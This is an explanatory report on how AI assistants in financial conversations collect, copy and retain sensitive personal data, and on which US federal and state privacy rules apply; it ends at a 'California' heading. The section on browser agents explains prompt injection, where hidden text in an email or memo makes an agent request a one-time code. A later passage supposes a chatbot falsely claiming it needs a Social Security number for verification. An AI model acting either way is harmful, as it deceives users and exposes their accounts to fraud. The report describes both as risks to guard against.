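# Keeping AI assistants from soliciting or retaining sensitive personal data in financial conversations

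## Where personal data goes in a financial conversation

Banks' chatbots and general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now answer questions about debts, taxes, mortgages and savings. Most of these questions require some personal facts, such as an income or a loan balance. Few require an identifier, which is data that singles out a person or account, such as a Social Security number, card number or account number. Almost none require a credential, which is a secret that gives access to an account, such as a password, PIN or one-time code. Users type identifiers and credentials anyway, and sometimes an assistant solicits them by asking outright or by steering the conversation towards them.

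A homeowner might ask an assistant whether to refinance a mortgage. The useful facts are the remaining balance, the current rate, the years left, the new rate and the closing costs. The homeowner also types in a Social Security number because lenders ask for one, although the calculation doesn't need it. By the time the reply appears, several copies of the number probably exist, and more may follow.

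### The path of one typed number

The user's message first enters the context window, the text a model can read when it writes a reply. That text also includes the operator's instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results. A language model doesn't retain anything between replies, so the software normally resends the whole conversation at each turn. The model therefore receives a number from the first message of a ten-turn chat ten times, and can repeat it in any of its ten replies. This copy is usually short-lived and is held by the company that runs the model.

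The operator, the company that offers the assistant to the public, keeps a longer-lived copy of the conversation so that the user can scroll back and staff can trace faults and complaints. The same text can easily end up in an error log or a support ticket.

If the operator rents its model from another company, the message also goes to that model provider, which may keep its own logs. OpenAI is both the operator and the provider of ChatGPT. Bank chatbots often involve more companies. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, describes several arrangements: a firm called Kasisto supplied chatbots to JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, Truist built its assistant on an Amazon service, and Wells Fargo used Google's cloud. These examples date from 2022 and 2023 and may have changed, but customers would probably not have guessed any of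 them. Vendors can also expose data. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*).

Saved memory is another copy that the operator holds, made up of notes that an assistant stores outside the model and brings into later conversations. If the assistant saves the homeowner's number with the refinancing plan, the number can appear in the context window months later, in a chat about something else. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a dedicated store of "financial memories" for goals and obligations. Users delete those memories on one page and delete conversations separately, so deleting one may not delete the other.

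Staff or contractors may also read the number when companies have them review some conversations to check quality or investigate abuse, and a bank employee who takes over from the chatbot may see it in the transcript. Stanford researchers examined 28 policy documents from six large US companies and identified human review, retention and model training as routes of exposure, according to *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026), a news report on a state consumer alert.

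Personal data is hardest to delete once it has been used to train a model. Some companies reuse conversations to train later models, a practice older than ChatGPT. Capital One trained its chatbot Eno, launched in 2017, on real customer conversations. A model may memorise personal data from its training text, which means it stores specific passages in its weights and can later reproduce them. Researchers test for this by planting a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data and checking whether the model reproduces it. Users can often opt out of training, but few do. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 UK users of AI assistants and found that 7% had opted out. Many also wrongly believed that a model could unlearn their data afterwards.

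Each company that stores the conversation probably also keeps backups of its databases, and deleting a chat from the live database does not immediately delete it from the backups.

Nearly all of these copies are made from the first one, so it matters a great deal where the operator redacts (removes or masks) identifiers. Redacting before the text reaches the model keeps identifiers out of every later store. If the operator redacts only its own logs, it has already sent them to the provider.

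Redaction on the operator's servers does not stop copies from leaving through the web page itself. Many chat sites carry trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics companies. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited 42 chat platforms in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Titles leak because the platform generates one from the user's message and uses it as the page title, which the tracker collects on every site where it runs. Among the 25 general-purpose platforms, 13 leaked titles or prompts, and on eight of those a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. The sample contained no banks, and the researchers asked about things like dentists and the weather and never entered a Social Security number, but a tracker that receives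 a whole prompt would also receive any such number in it.

TechSpot's *US banks are reportedly sending your Social Security number* (2026) describes an investigation in which security researchers Sam Jadali and Subham Chatterjee monitored traffic from financial institutions for more than two months. They found that online application forms at eight US institutions sent personal data to outside companies such as X and Reddit while applicants were still typing. The data included Social Security numbers that had been hashed, or scrambled with a one-way formula. Hashing gives a nine-digit number little protection because a computer can hash every possible number, at most a billion, and look for the match. The researchers reported recovering the underlying data easily. The data came from forms rather than chatbots, but scripts that read a form could also read a chat window on the same page unless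 the bank isolates it.

### Three settings

How much of this matters depends on where the conversation takes place. A bank already has its customers' Social Security numbers and account numbers on file, so there is no benefit in its chatbot asking a logged-in customer for them. The main danger is that numbers previously kept in one well-guarded system also end up in transcripts and with vendors.

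A general assistant with linked accounts starts with no customer records and gets its data through a data aggregator, a company that connects apps to customers' accounts at many banks. OpenAI launched such a service, using the aggregator Plaid, on 15 May 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in June. The service covers more than 12,000 institutions. The Next Web reported that Perplexity had added Plaid connections one day before OpenAI. Cohen (2026) reported in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* that Claude and Muse were also moving into personal finance by November.

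To link a financial account, the user signs in outside the chat, and the app typically receives an access token, a revocable key that lets it read or use the account within set limits without holding the password. OpenAI says ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but cannot see full account numbers or change anything. Linking removes most of the reason to type an identifier, but it gives the assistant company a long record of what the user earns and spends. If the user disconnects the account, OpenAI deletes the synced data, but financial details in the conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations too.

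An agent that acts on a bank's website is the least settled case. It reads pages and fills in fields in a browser for the user, so anything the bank displays can enter the context window, including an account number the user never typed. Unless the user logs in personally, the agent has an apparent reason to ask for the password, which a well-designed chatbot never has. Reading arbitrary pages also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the text make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. For instance, a line in an email or payment memo could make the agent ask for a one-time code. Many users would struggle to spot such an attack. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, in which 43% were not confident they could tell whether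 an agent's request for information or access was legitimate.

### Four classes of data

Personal data differ in how much harm exposure does and in how easily the owner can replace them, so it is a mistake to design for them as a single category.

| Class | Examples | What exposure allows | Replacing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Password, PIN, one-time code | Immediate entry to an account, and often transfers out of it | Minutes |
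| Fixed identifiers | Social Security number, date of birth | Loans, accounts and tax claims in the victim's name, for years | Rarely possible for a Social Security number, impossible for a birth date |
| Account and card numbers | Credit card number, checking account number | Fraudulent charges and debits, which banks can often reverse | Days for a card; longer for a bank account, since deposits and automatic payments must move too |
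| Transaction histories | Card statements, bank feeds | Inferences about health, religion or relationships; material for convincing scams | Impossible |

A stolen password does the fastest damage but is the easiest to change, while a stolen Social Security number does damage more slowly and is very hard to replace. The homeowner in the example therefore typed one of the worst things to disclose and gained nothing by it.

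Transaction histories can also reveal sensitive facts without containing any identifier. Payments to a dialysis clinic, a monthly gift to a mosque or a divorce lawyer's retainer appear as ordinary words and amounts, so a filter that looks for nine-digit numbers will miss them. Removing names doesn't make such material anonymous either. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, filtered out messages in which users stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, and had a language model infer such traits from the rest. On the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the model reached 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. The study used chats rather than bank records, but a bank feed is arguably more revealing because it lists what people did, not only what they asked about.

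The central term in US financial privacy law, nonpublic personal information, spans the classes above. It is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's name for the personal financial information the Act protects.

### How many people do this

Bank chatbots were common before the current models. The CFPB estimated that more than 98 million people used them in 2022, which it gave as about 37% of the US population, though that percentage fits the adult population better. It also cited a projection of 110.9 million users by 2026. The ten largest commercial banks all had a chatbot. Many were simple menus that could do little more than log a stray number.

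General assistants have since overtaken them. In May 2026, OpenAI counted more than 200 million people a month asking ChatGPT about money. That figure is monthly and does not appear to be limited to the US, while the CFPB's is annual and covers only the US, so the two don't show a trend. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots and 24% used them daily, based on a representative sample of 5,119. PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* (2026) reports that nearly one in four consumers had used AI to manage money in the past year.

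Even if only one in a thousand of the people who ask ChatGPT about money typed an identifier in a given month, that would be 200,000 people.

### What people say they share, and what they type

In surveys, people are wary of sharing financial and identifying information with chatbots. Tran and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Social Security numbers were among the items most often rated that way. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found strong reluctance to share Social Security, card and phone numbers among 267 US users, recruited partly through social media and friends. The UK respondents of Malki and colleagues set similar limits on what they would share. In the SEON survey, 15% said they would share financial information with an AI agent, and 32% said they would share nothing.

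Yet 35% of the respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues also said that they discussed personal finances with ChatGPT. These answers can be consistent, since people can ask for help with a budget without typing an account number. Finding out whether they type such numbers requires looking at logs.

Zaman and Garimella used a language model to sort 1.24 million messages that users had donated, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Of those, 5.9% concerned wealth or salary, 2.0% contained personal identifiers and 1.9% contained account credentials. Identifiers and credentials therefore appeared in about 1.3% of all messages, or one in 75. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which seems to draw on the same donations, counts 1,252 donors, so the average would be about thirteen such messages per person over their whole history. The donors lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria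 and Pakistan and were paid to take part, so the rate may not carry over to Americans. The categories also cover more than finance, since a password for a test server presumably counts as a credential. Still, some of these users did share the kinds of data that people elsewhere say they guard most closely.

Older studies help explain how personal data enters these conversations. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined real ChatGPT conversations and found users pasting in whole data tables, other people's details, and personal information that the task may not have required. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Few of those users probably intended to disclose anything; they may, for example, have wanted a letter translated that contained an account number.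 ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn from open release because it contained Social Security numbers and other identifying details.

The surveys and the logs can both be right, because people refuse when asked directly about sharing a Social Security number but overlook the same number on page three of a document. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports similar behavior. Ten computer science students used a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising text and drafting emails, working with material in which the researchers had embedded sensitive details. The students concentrated on the task and showed limited concern for privacy. In another session, a panel appeared when they pressed send, highlighted the sensitive items and offered to mask them, and the students began to protect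 the data, sometimes by hand. A study of ten students handling invented data cannot show how large the effect would be among bank customers, but it suggests that an assistant that merely refrains from asking for identifiers will still receive many of them.

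## Federal rules: what the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires

The US has separate federal privacy laws for different industries rather than one general law, and the main law for finance is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Act limits how financial institutions disclose people's information, requires them to keep it secure, and bans anyone from obtaining it by deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes the Act as the most comprehensive law on financial data.

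Whether the Act protects the homeowner's Social Security number depends mostly on who runs the assistant. A bank that receives the number has to secure it and can share it only under certain conditions. A company like OpenAI may have no duties under the Act when it receives the same number, but the question is unsettled.

### Which companies are financial institutions

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act defines a financial institution as a company whose business is an activity that the Bank Holding Company Act lists as "financial in nature", or incidental to such an activity. The list includes lending, moving money, insuring people and giving financial advice.

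The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees many of the firms that aren't banks. Its security regulation, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002; current text in the online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, or eCFR), gives examples of financial institutions. They include tax preparers, mortgage brokers and credit counselors, so these firms' chatbots fall under the Act. Less obvious examples include a company that prints checks and a career counselor who places people in bank jobs.

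To count as a financial institution under the FTC's rules, a company must also be "significantly engaged" in financial activities. A grocery store doesn't qualify just by cashing shoppers' checks. A car dealership that regularly offers long leases does qualify, but only for its leasing business.

A vendor that supplies a bank's chatbot can have obligations even if it is not itself a "financial institution" under the Act. The FTC calls such a vendor a "service provider", and the institution that hires it must impose security duties on it by contract.

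### Which data the Act protects

If the operator is a financial institution, nearly everything a user types into its assistant is nonpublic personal information. The term covers whatever a consumer provides to obtain a financial product or service, whatever results from a transaction, and whatever else the institution obtains while providing the service. The FTC's examples include account balances, card purchases, data from web cookies and the fact that someone is a customer. Information can qualify even if the institution didn't need it, so a Social Security number that a homeowner volunteers to a lender's chatbot while asking about refinancing would almost certainly be covered.

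The main exceptions are publicly available information and data that doesn't identify anyone, such as records stripped of names, addresses and account numbers. A card history without those details could therefore fall outside the Act, even though a language model may still infer the cardholder's religion or health from it.

The rules also distinguish consumers from customers. Someone who gives a lender personal information while asking about a loan is a consumer, even if no loan follows. A customer has a continuing relationship, such as an account. The FTC's security regulation protects records about customers, so it may not cover a number typed by a visitor who never opens an account. In practice, an operator can hardly run a separate, weaker system for these visitors, because it often can't tell which of them will become customers.

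### Which regulator's version applies

Several agencies write rules under the Act, and the type of operator determines which ones matter.

| Operator | Privacy rules | Security rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank or federally insured credit union | Regulation P, written by the CFPB | Standards written by its banking or credit union regulator |
| Nonbank lender, tax preparer or credit counselor | Regulation P | The FTC's Safeguards Rule |
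| Brokerage or investment adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulation S-P | Regulation S-P |
| Insurer | State insurance rules | State insurance rules |

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 split rulemaking between the CFPB and the FTC. According to the FTC, the law transferred most of the power to write privacy rules to the new CFPB but did not transfer the power to write security rules.

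Regulation S-P covers both privacy and security. The SEC amended it in May 2024 to require firms to have an incident response program and to notify affected people within 30 days of learning of a breach. Firms must also ensure that their service providers report breaches to them within 72 hours. Larger firms had until 3 December 2025 to comply, and smaller ones had until 3 June 2026. Unless the SEC has since changed those dates, the amended rule now applies to any AI assistant used by a brokerage or registered adviser.

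### The Privacy Rule: notices, opt-outs and reuse

Regulation P, often called the Privacy Rule, mostly covers disclosure to other companies. An institution must give its customers a notice of its privacy practices. Before it gives a consumer's information to an unaffiliated company, it must generally tell the consumer and let them opt out. In 2015, Congress relaxed the requirement to repeat the notice every year for institutions that share data only under the Act's exceptions and haven't changed their practices.

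Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Overview of Federal Consumer Privacy and Security Laws for Financial Services* says the opt-out applies only "in certain circumstances", and the exceptions are broad. An institution doesn't have to offer an opt-out when it shares data to carry out a transaction the customer requested, to prevent fraud, or to have a vendor perform services for it. A bank's customer therefore can't use the Act to stop the bank from sending a conversation to the company that runs its AI model.

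Under Regulation P, a company that receives data through one of these exceptions can generally use it only for the purpose that justified the sharing. A model provider can process a bank's transcripts to answer the bank's customers, but training its own general-purpose model on them would probably count as a different purpose. The limit doesn't apply to a bank that trains its own chatbot on its customers' conversations, as Capital One did with Eno, because the bank hasn't shared the data with another company.

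One provision bars an institution from giving an unaffiliated company a customer's account number or access code for use in telemarketing, direct mail or email marketing. Sharing a number for any other reason is subject only to the general rules.

Outside trackers raise a more immediate problem. Applicants at the eight institutions whose application forms sent data to companies such as X and Reddit are consumers under the Act, whether or not they get the loan. No exception seems to cover sending their hashed Social Security numbers to an advertising company before they had submitted the form. A bank whose chat page carries the same scripts would have the same problem.

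### The Safeguards Rule: security, disposal and breaches

The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires each institution to have a written security program overseen by a named person. The program must be based on an assessment of the risks to customer information, which the rule defines as any record, in any form, containing nonpublic personal information about a customer. A chat transcript meets that definition, and so does an error log or support ticket that contains part of one. To comply, an operator must secure its debugging logs as well as its customer database.

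The rule requires encryption of customer information in storage and in transit over outside networks. If encryption isn't feasible, the person in charge of the security program can approve an effective alternative. Encryption protects transcripts if the file is stolen, but it doesn't keep sensitive numbers from the model, which has to read plain text to reply.

The access rules probably affect the design of an assistant more. Staff may see only the customer information that their work requires, and customers may see only their own. So the software has to identify the user before it gives the model any records, and reviewers shouldn't have unrestricted access to the transcripts. The institution must also log what authorised users do with the data and use multi-factor authentication (at least two kinds of proof of identity) or controls at least roughly as secure.

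An institution that uses an outside model or chatbot must choose a vendor that can protect the data, write the safeguards into the contract, and reassess the vendor periodically. The institution remains responsible for its own compliance.

The FTC has amended the rule twice in recent years. *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) added most of the detailed requirements, and a 2023 amendment of the same name added the duty to report breaches. As of August 2026, the main thresholds and time limits were as follows.

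| Duty | Threshold or time limit |
| --- | --- |
| Dispose of customer information | Two years after its last use in providing a product or service to that customer |
| Report a breach to the FTC | Within 30 days of discovery, if it involves at least 500 consumers |
| Test security | Penetration test every year and vulnerability assessment at least every six months, unless the institution monitors continuously |
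| Report to the board | At least once a year, in writing |
| Small-institution exemption | Fewer than 5,000 consumers: no duty to have a written risk assessment or incident response plan, follow the testing schedule above or report to the board |

An institution can keep information past the disposal deadline if a law requires it, if it needs the information for a legitimate business purpose, or if the way it stores the data makes targeted deletion impractical. The deadline also runs from the last use of the information, so a saved memory that the assistant loads into every conversation might never reach it. However, the rule also requires institutions to review their retention policies periodically to minimise unnecessary retention.

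The breach provision is stricter. If an outsider could get at unencrypted customer information, the FTC presumes that the outsider took it unless the institution has reliable evidence to the contrary. If the files that WotNot left exposed had included unencrypted records of a mortgage lender's customers, a lack of proof that anyone downloaded them would not have excused the lender from reporting. A breach counts as discovered as soon as any employee or agent knows about it, even if nobody tells management. The report goes to the FTC, while the duty to tell the affected people comes mainly from state law.

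Banks follow guidelines from their own regulators, which address similar topics but leave banks more discretion. For example, a bank must consider whether encryption is appropriate and adopt it if so. In 2021 the banking agencies also adopted a rule giving banks 36 hours to report serious computer incidents to their regulator. The agencies are now revising their guidance on managing third-party risks, including those from vendors, and in November 2026 they gave the public an extra month to comment on the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Extend Comment Window for Bank Partner Guidance* (2026). A bank choosing a chatbot supplier should expect the final version to affect its contracts.

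### The ban on false pretences

The Act's ban on "pretexting", or obtaining customer information by false pretences, applies to everyone, whereas the rules above apply to financial institutions and, through them, their vendors. The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent Access to Financial Information* prohibits any person from obtaining, or trying to obtain, a financial institution's customer information about someone else by making a false statement to the institution's staff or to the customer. Deliberate violations are crimes.

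A scammer who sets up a fake bank chatbot and asks visitors for their account numbers plainly violates this ban, even if the attempt fails. Someone who plants a prompt injection that makes a legitimate assistant falsely tell its user that the bank needs a one-time code also violates it, at least if the code gives access to the customer's records.

A real assistant that gives a false reason for requesting data is a harder case. A budgeting chatbot might say it needs a Social Security number to "verify your account" when it can't verify anything, and the user may well comply. But the Act protects information that a financial institution holds about its customer, and whether a number the user types from memory counts is arguable. A court would also have to decide whose false statement it was, since it may be that nobody at the company intended it. The FTC's general power to act against unfair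 or deceptive practices looks like a better fit.

The ban does not apply when an institution tests its own security procedures, so a bank can have testers try to trick its chatbot into revealing customer records without breaking this part of the law.

### No limit on what an institution may ask

The Act does not generally limit what a financial institution may ask a customer for. For example, it would not prohibit a bank from programming its chatbot to require a Social Security number before giving out the bank's opening hours, though the bank would then have to protect the number and restrict its disclosure.

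The Safeguards Rule gives institutions a weak reason to collect less data, since an institution that assesses its risks honestly should notice that a number it never collects can't leak. But the rule doesn't oblige them to collect less, so most design choices that keep an assistant from soliciting identifiers go further than the Act requires. An operator therefore can't use compliance to show whether its assistant asks for too much or too little.

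### Bank chatbots and browser agents

The Act clearly applies to a bank's own chatbot because the bank is a financial institution, the logged-in user is a customer, and the transcripts are customer information. The difficulties are practical, such as finding every copy of the transcripts and holding every vendor to its contract.

The CFPB's 2023 paper on chatbots was the closest thing to a federal statement on AI assistants in financial conversations. In it, the Bureau warned that a bank could break consumer protection law if its chatbot gave wrong answers or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge, and that chat logs were a privacy and security risk. The paper was a research report and created no legal duties. The duties it described come from separate statutes and regulations. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The chatbot paper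 was not guidance and doesn't seem to have been among them, but the Bureau doesn't appear to have reaffirmed it either, so it is best read as a record of the Bureau's views in 2023.

When a customer uses an AI agent on a bank's website, the bank's duties don't change, but the customer's information also reaches the agent's operator. The bank didn't choose that company and has no contract with it, so the rules on overseeing service providers don't cover it; in effect, the customer has passed the data on. Whether the Act protects the operator's copy depends on whether the operator is itself a financial institution. The same is true for a general assistant with linked accounts.

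### Is an AI company that reads bank accounts a financial institution?

The Act arguably covers companies that operate AI finance assistants, because financial advice is on the list of financial activities. An assistant that reads someone's transactions and suggests how to pay off a debt is giving something very similar. The list also includes processing financial data for others. In the FTC's examples, a person who obtains "financial, investment, or economic advisory services" for a fee is a customer, which arguably describes subscribers who pay for ChatGPT's Pro or Plus plan and use its finance service. If an assistant also matched users with lenders or card issuers, its operator might be a "finder", a category that the FTC added in 2021.

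The main argument against applying the Act to OpenAI is that the company may not meet the "significantly engaged" threshold. OpenAI sells a general-purpose assistant that people also use for cooking and code, and it could compare itself to the grocery store that cashes checks. An AI company can also say that it provides general information and leaves advice to professionals. Finally, Congress would have less reason to consider a bill that adds data aggregators by name if it thought the Act already covered everyone who gathers data from bank accounts.

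These objections seem weaker for a dedicated finance service than for ordinary chat. OpenAI built a product specifically for managing money, while a grocery store cashes checks as a sideline to selling food. The size of the rest of the business may not matter much either, because a dealership can be a financial institution for its leases alone. As for the bill, legislators often write down what they think the law already implies. The most natural reading is probably that an AI company is a financial institution for its linked-account service but not for everything else it does.

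That reading is awkward because the homeowner's Social Security number would have federal protection if typed into the finance service but might have none if typed into an ordinary chat with the same assistant.

No federal regulator appears to have ruled on the question publicly. When OpenAI launched the service, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* asked what data the model would "see, retain and consume". OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions about how it stores and secures the data. Plaid said it shares data only with consumers' consent and for approved purposes, but this does not cover what OpenAI must do with the data after receiving it.

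Many state privacy laws exempt financial institutions or the data that the Act covers, so an AI company outside the Act may face state rules that are stricter than the federal ones. The Safeguards Rule mostly requires ordinary good security, and a cautious operator can follow it for linked accounts without conceding that it has to.

### The stalled data-access rule

A different federal rule would have made the question less important. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their own financial data, and in October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule to implement it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies would have had to share up to 24 months of transactions electronically with apps the customer authorised. The largest would have had to comply in April 2026.

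The rule also allowed the apps to collect, use and keep only what was reasonably necessary for the service the customer had requested. It required them to meet the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security standards even if they were not financial institutions. Both requirements would have applied to an AI company that got its data this way.

None of this is in force. Banks challenged the rule, and a federal court in Kentucky paused its compliance dates on 29 October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. The Bureau had already begun to reconsider the rule, asking among other things who may act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge for access, and how large the security and privacy risks are. Its decision on who counts as a representative could determine whether an AI agent can request data for its user.

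In January 2026 the Bureau dropped its plan for a quick interim rule and chose the full process with public comment (CU Times, *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite*, 2026). By early August it had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, one of the last steps before publication. The proposal's contents were not yet public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). A published proposal would not bind anyone until the Bureau had considered comments and issued a final rule. Meanwhile, services such as ChatGPT's get their data under private agreements.

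### The bill to amend the Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would add the missing limit on collection. Representative Bill Huizenga and three other Republicans introduced it on 21 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026) would allow a financial institution to collect only the nonpublic personal information that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for its purpose. Starting two years after enactment, a chatbot that demanded a Social Security number to answer a question about opening hours would break federal law.

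Several other provisions would affect assistants:

- Passwords, PINs and answers to security questions would expressly become nonpublic personal information. They probably qualify now when a customer types them to get a service, but the current definition doesn't name them.
- An aggregator or other outside company could use a customer's credentials to get into an account only after explaining the risks and offering an opt-out. If it had done so, the bank could not refuse the request on that ground. An agent that logs in with its user's password would probably come under this provision, which permits the practice with a warning.
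- Privacy notices would have to describe how the institution uses AI to collect and process personal information.
- Former customers could ask an institution to delete their data, with exceptions, and would get an answer within 45 days in most cases.

The bill would not clearly settle the status of AI companies. It would add "financial data aggregators" to the definition of a financial institution, but only if handling such data is their "primary business purpose", which describes Plaid much better than OpenAI.

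Its strictest section requires consent before an institution collects "sensitive" information. The list of sensitive information includes religion, health diagnoses and precise location, but leaves out Social Security numbers and account numbers. The part on religion and health is also limited to "nonfinancial" information, so it might not cover a card payment to a mosque or a dialysis clinic.

In exchange for these duties, the bill would override state privacy and security laws for financial institutions and the data the Act covers. States can currently set stricter rules than federal law. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) describes this as a trade, since the industry has wanted a single national standard for years. ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans unveil data privacy bills* (2026) reports that a companion bill, the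 SECURE Data Act, would set privacy standards for the rest of the economy and exempt financial institutions.

Congress was still considering the GUARD bill in August. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but for now any legal limit on what an operator's assistant may ask for has to come from state law.

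## State privacy rules and their exemptions for financial data

Most states with a general privacy law let companies collect only the personal data they reasonably need, a limit that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lacks. Downs Rachlin Martin's *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* counts 19 such laws in effect in 2026 and four more taking effect in 2027 or 2028. But these laws exempt most of the data banks hold, so they affect a company like OpenAI more than a bank. Banks do have to follow most of the older state laws on Social Security numbers, data breaches and wiretapping, which have fewer exemptions.

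### Two kinds of exemption

Under an entity-level exemption, a state's privacy law does not apply to any company that is a financial institution under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A data-level exemption covers only the data subject to that Act, so the state law still applies to the company's other data. Virginia has both exemptions, while California has only the data-level one.

Suppose a bank and an AI company each hold the same log of the homeowner's refinancing chat, which includes a name, a loan balance and a Social Security number.

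| Who holds the log | Virginia | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank | Exempt, like everything else the bank holds | Exempt, because the federal Act covers the log |
| An AI company that is not a financial institution | State law applies | State law applies |
| An AI company that is a financial institution for its linked-account service only | Arguably exempt, perhaps along with the company's other data | Exempt if the log comes from that service; state law applies to ordinary chats |

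The bank's log is exempt in both states, but some of its other data is exempt only in Virginia. If someone who isn't a customer opens the chat on the bank's home page to ask about parking, and the page records their device and location, the federal Act probably doesn't cover the record, so California's law would apply to it.

An entity-level exemption could greatly benefit an AI company. EPIC's *Delaware Testimony in Support of H.B. 380* argues that such an exemption could free Apple, Amazon or Google from a state's entire privacy law if one arm of the business received enough financial information from banks. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, was lobbying for a narrower exemption at the time, and a court might well refuse to read the exemption that broadly. A state could also apply its exemption only to the financial arm, as the FTC does with car dealerships that offer leases. But the state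 laws generally exempt "a financial institution" without adding "to the extent that it acts as one", which gives EPIC's argument some support.

### Which states have narrowed their exemptions

The CFPB's *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data* (2024) examined the laws that 18 states passed between January 2018 and July 2024. All of them exempted financial institutions, financial data or both. The Bureau warned that people could have weaker rights over their financial data than over their other data, and urged states to reconsider the exemptions. It listed California as the only state that exempted financial data but not financial institutions. The other 17 states differed more than this list suggests, because Oregon and Minnesota exempted only banks and similar firms, not every company covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as the Bureau acknowledged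 in footnotes.

The report is now out of date. Bloomberg Government's *What Financial Institutions Must Know About Evolving Privacy Laws* says Montana was the first state to withdraw a broad entity-level exemption and Connecticut followed soon after. Delaware's governor signed a similar change on 2 September 2026. All six states below also exempt data that the federal Act covers.

| State | Financial firms exempt as a whole | Position in December 2026 |
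| --- | --- | --- |
| California | None | In force |
| Oregon | Financial institutions as the state's bank law defines them, and certain insurers | In force |
| Minnesota | Chartered banks, credit unions and insurers, with their financial affiliates | In force since 31 July 2025 |
| Montana | Chartered banks and credit unions, with their financial affiliates, and certain insurers | In force since 1 October 2025 |
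| Connecticut | Banks and credit unions that meet three conditions, insurers, and regulated brokers and advisers | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Delaware | Banks, insurers and investment firms | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The other 13 laws in force appear to keep the broad exemption. Vermont's law, which takes effect in 2028, exempts banks and credit unions but not every company covered by the federal Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

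Nonbank lenders, tax preparers and data aggregators lose the most from these changes. Their customers' financial records stay exempt, but their marketing data and records of casual website visitors are no longer exempt. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.12 Scope; Exclusions* exempts federally covered data only if the company handles it in compliance with the federal Act, and Oregon Public Law's *ORS 646A.572* has similar wording. A mortgage lender whose chat page sent Social Security numbers to an advertising company without the notice that federal law requires could therefore lose the state exemption for that data too.

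### Connecticut's limits on sensitive data

Connecticut's amended law is probably the most demanding for anyone who runs a financial chatbot outside a bank. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) classes Social Security numbers as sensitive data, along with account log-ins and account or card numbers combined with the code needed to use them. A company may process sensitive data only if the person consents and the processing is reasonably necessary for its purpose, and both conditions must be met. An AI company that stores the homeowner's Social Security number after answering the refinancing question would struggle to show that it needs the number, even though the homeowner typed it freely.

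Most state privacy laws apply only above a minimum size, such as data on 25,000 residents in Montana. According to Perkins Coie's *Connecticut Pierces GLBA Veil*, Connecticut's is the only general state privacy law that applies to anyone who processes even one resident's sensitive data. A two-person company with a budgeting chatbot could come under it the first time a Connecticut user typed in a Social Security number.

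The Act also requires a company's privacy notice to state whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. When someone asks for a copy of their data, the company must say if it holds their Social Security number, account number or password, but must not include the number or password in its response. This stops an impostor from using an access request to obtain these details, and an assistant that answers such requests in chat needs the same restriction.

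Connecticut has since changed the part of its law on using data for new purposes, effective 1 October 2026, according to Covington's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round Up* (2026). An operator should check the current text before reusing old conversations.

Delaware will have a similar rule from January. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes a requirement for both consent and necessity, and a new duty to investigate outside companies before disclosing personal data to them. Some of the chat platforms that Bekos and colleagues found sending prompts to trackers might struggle to meet that duty.

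### California

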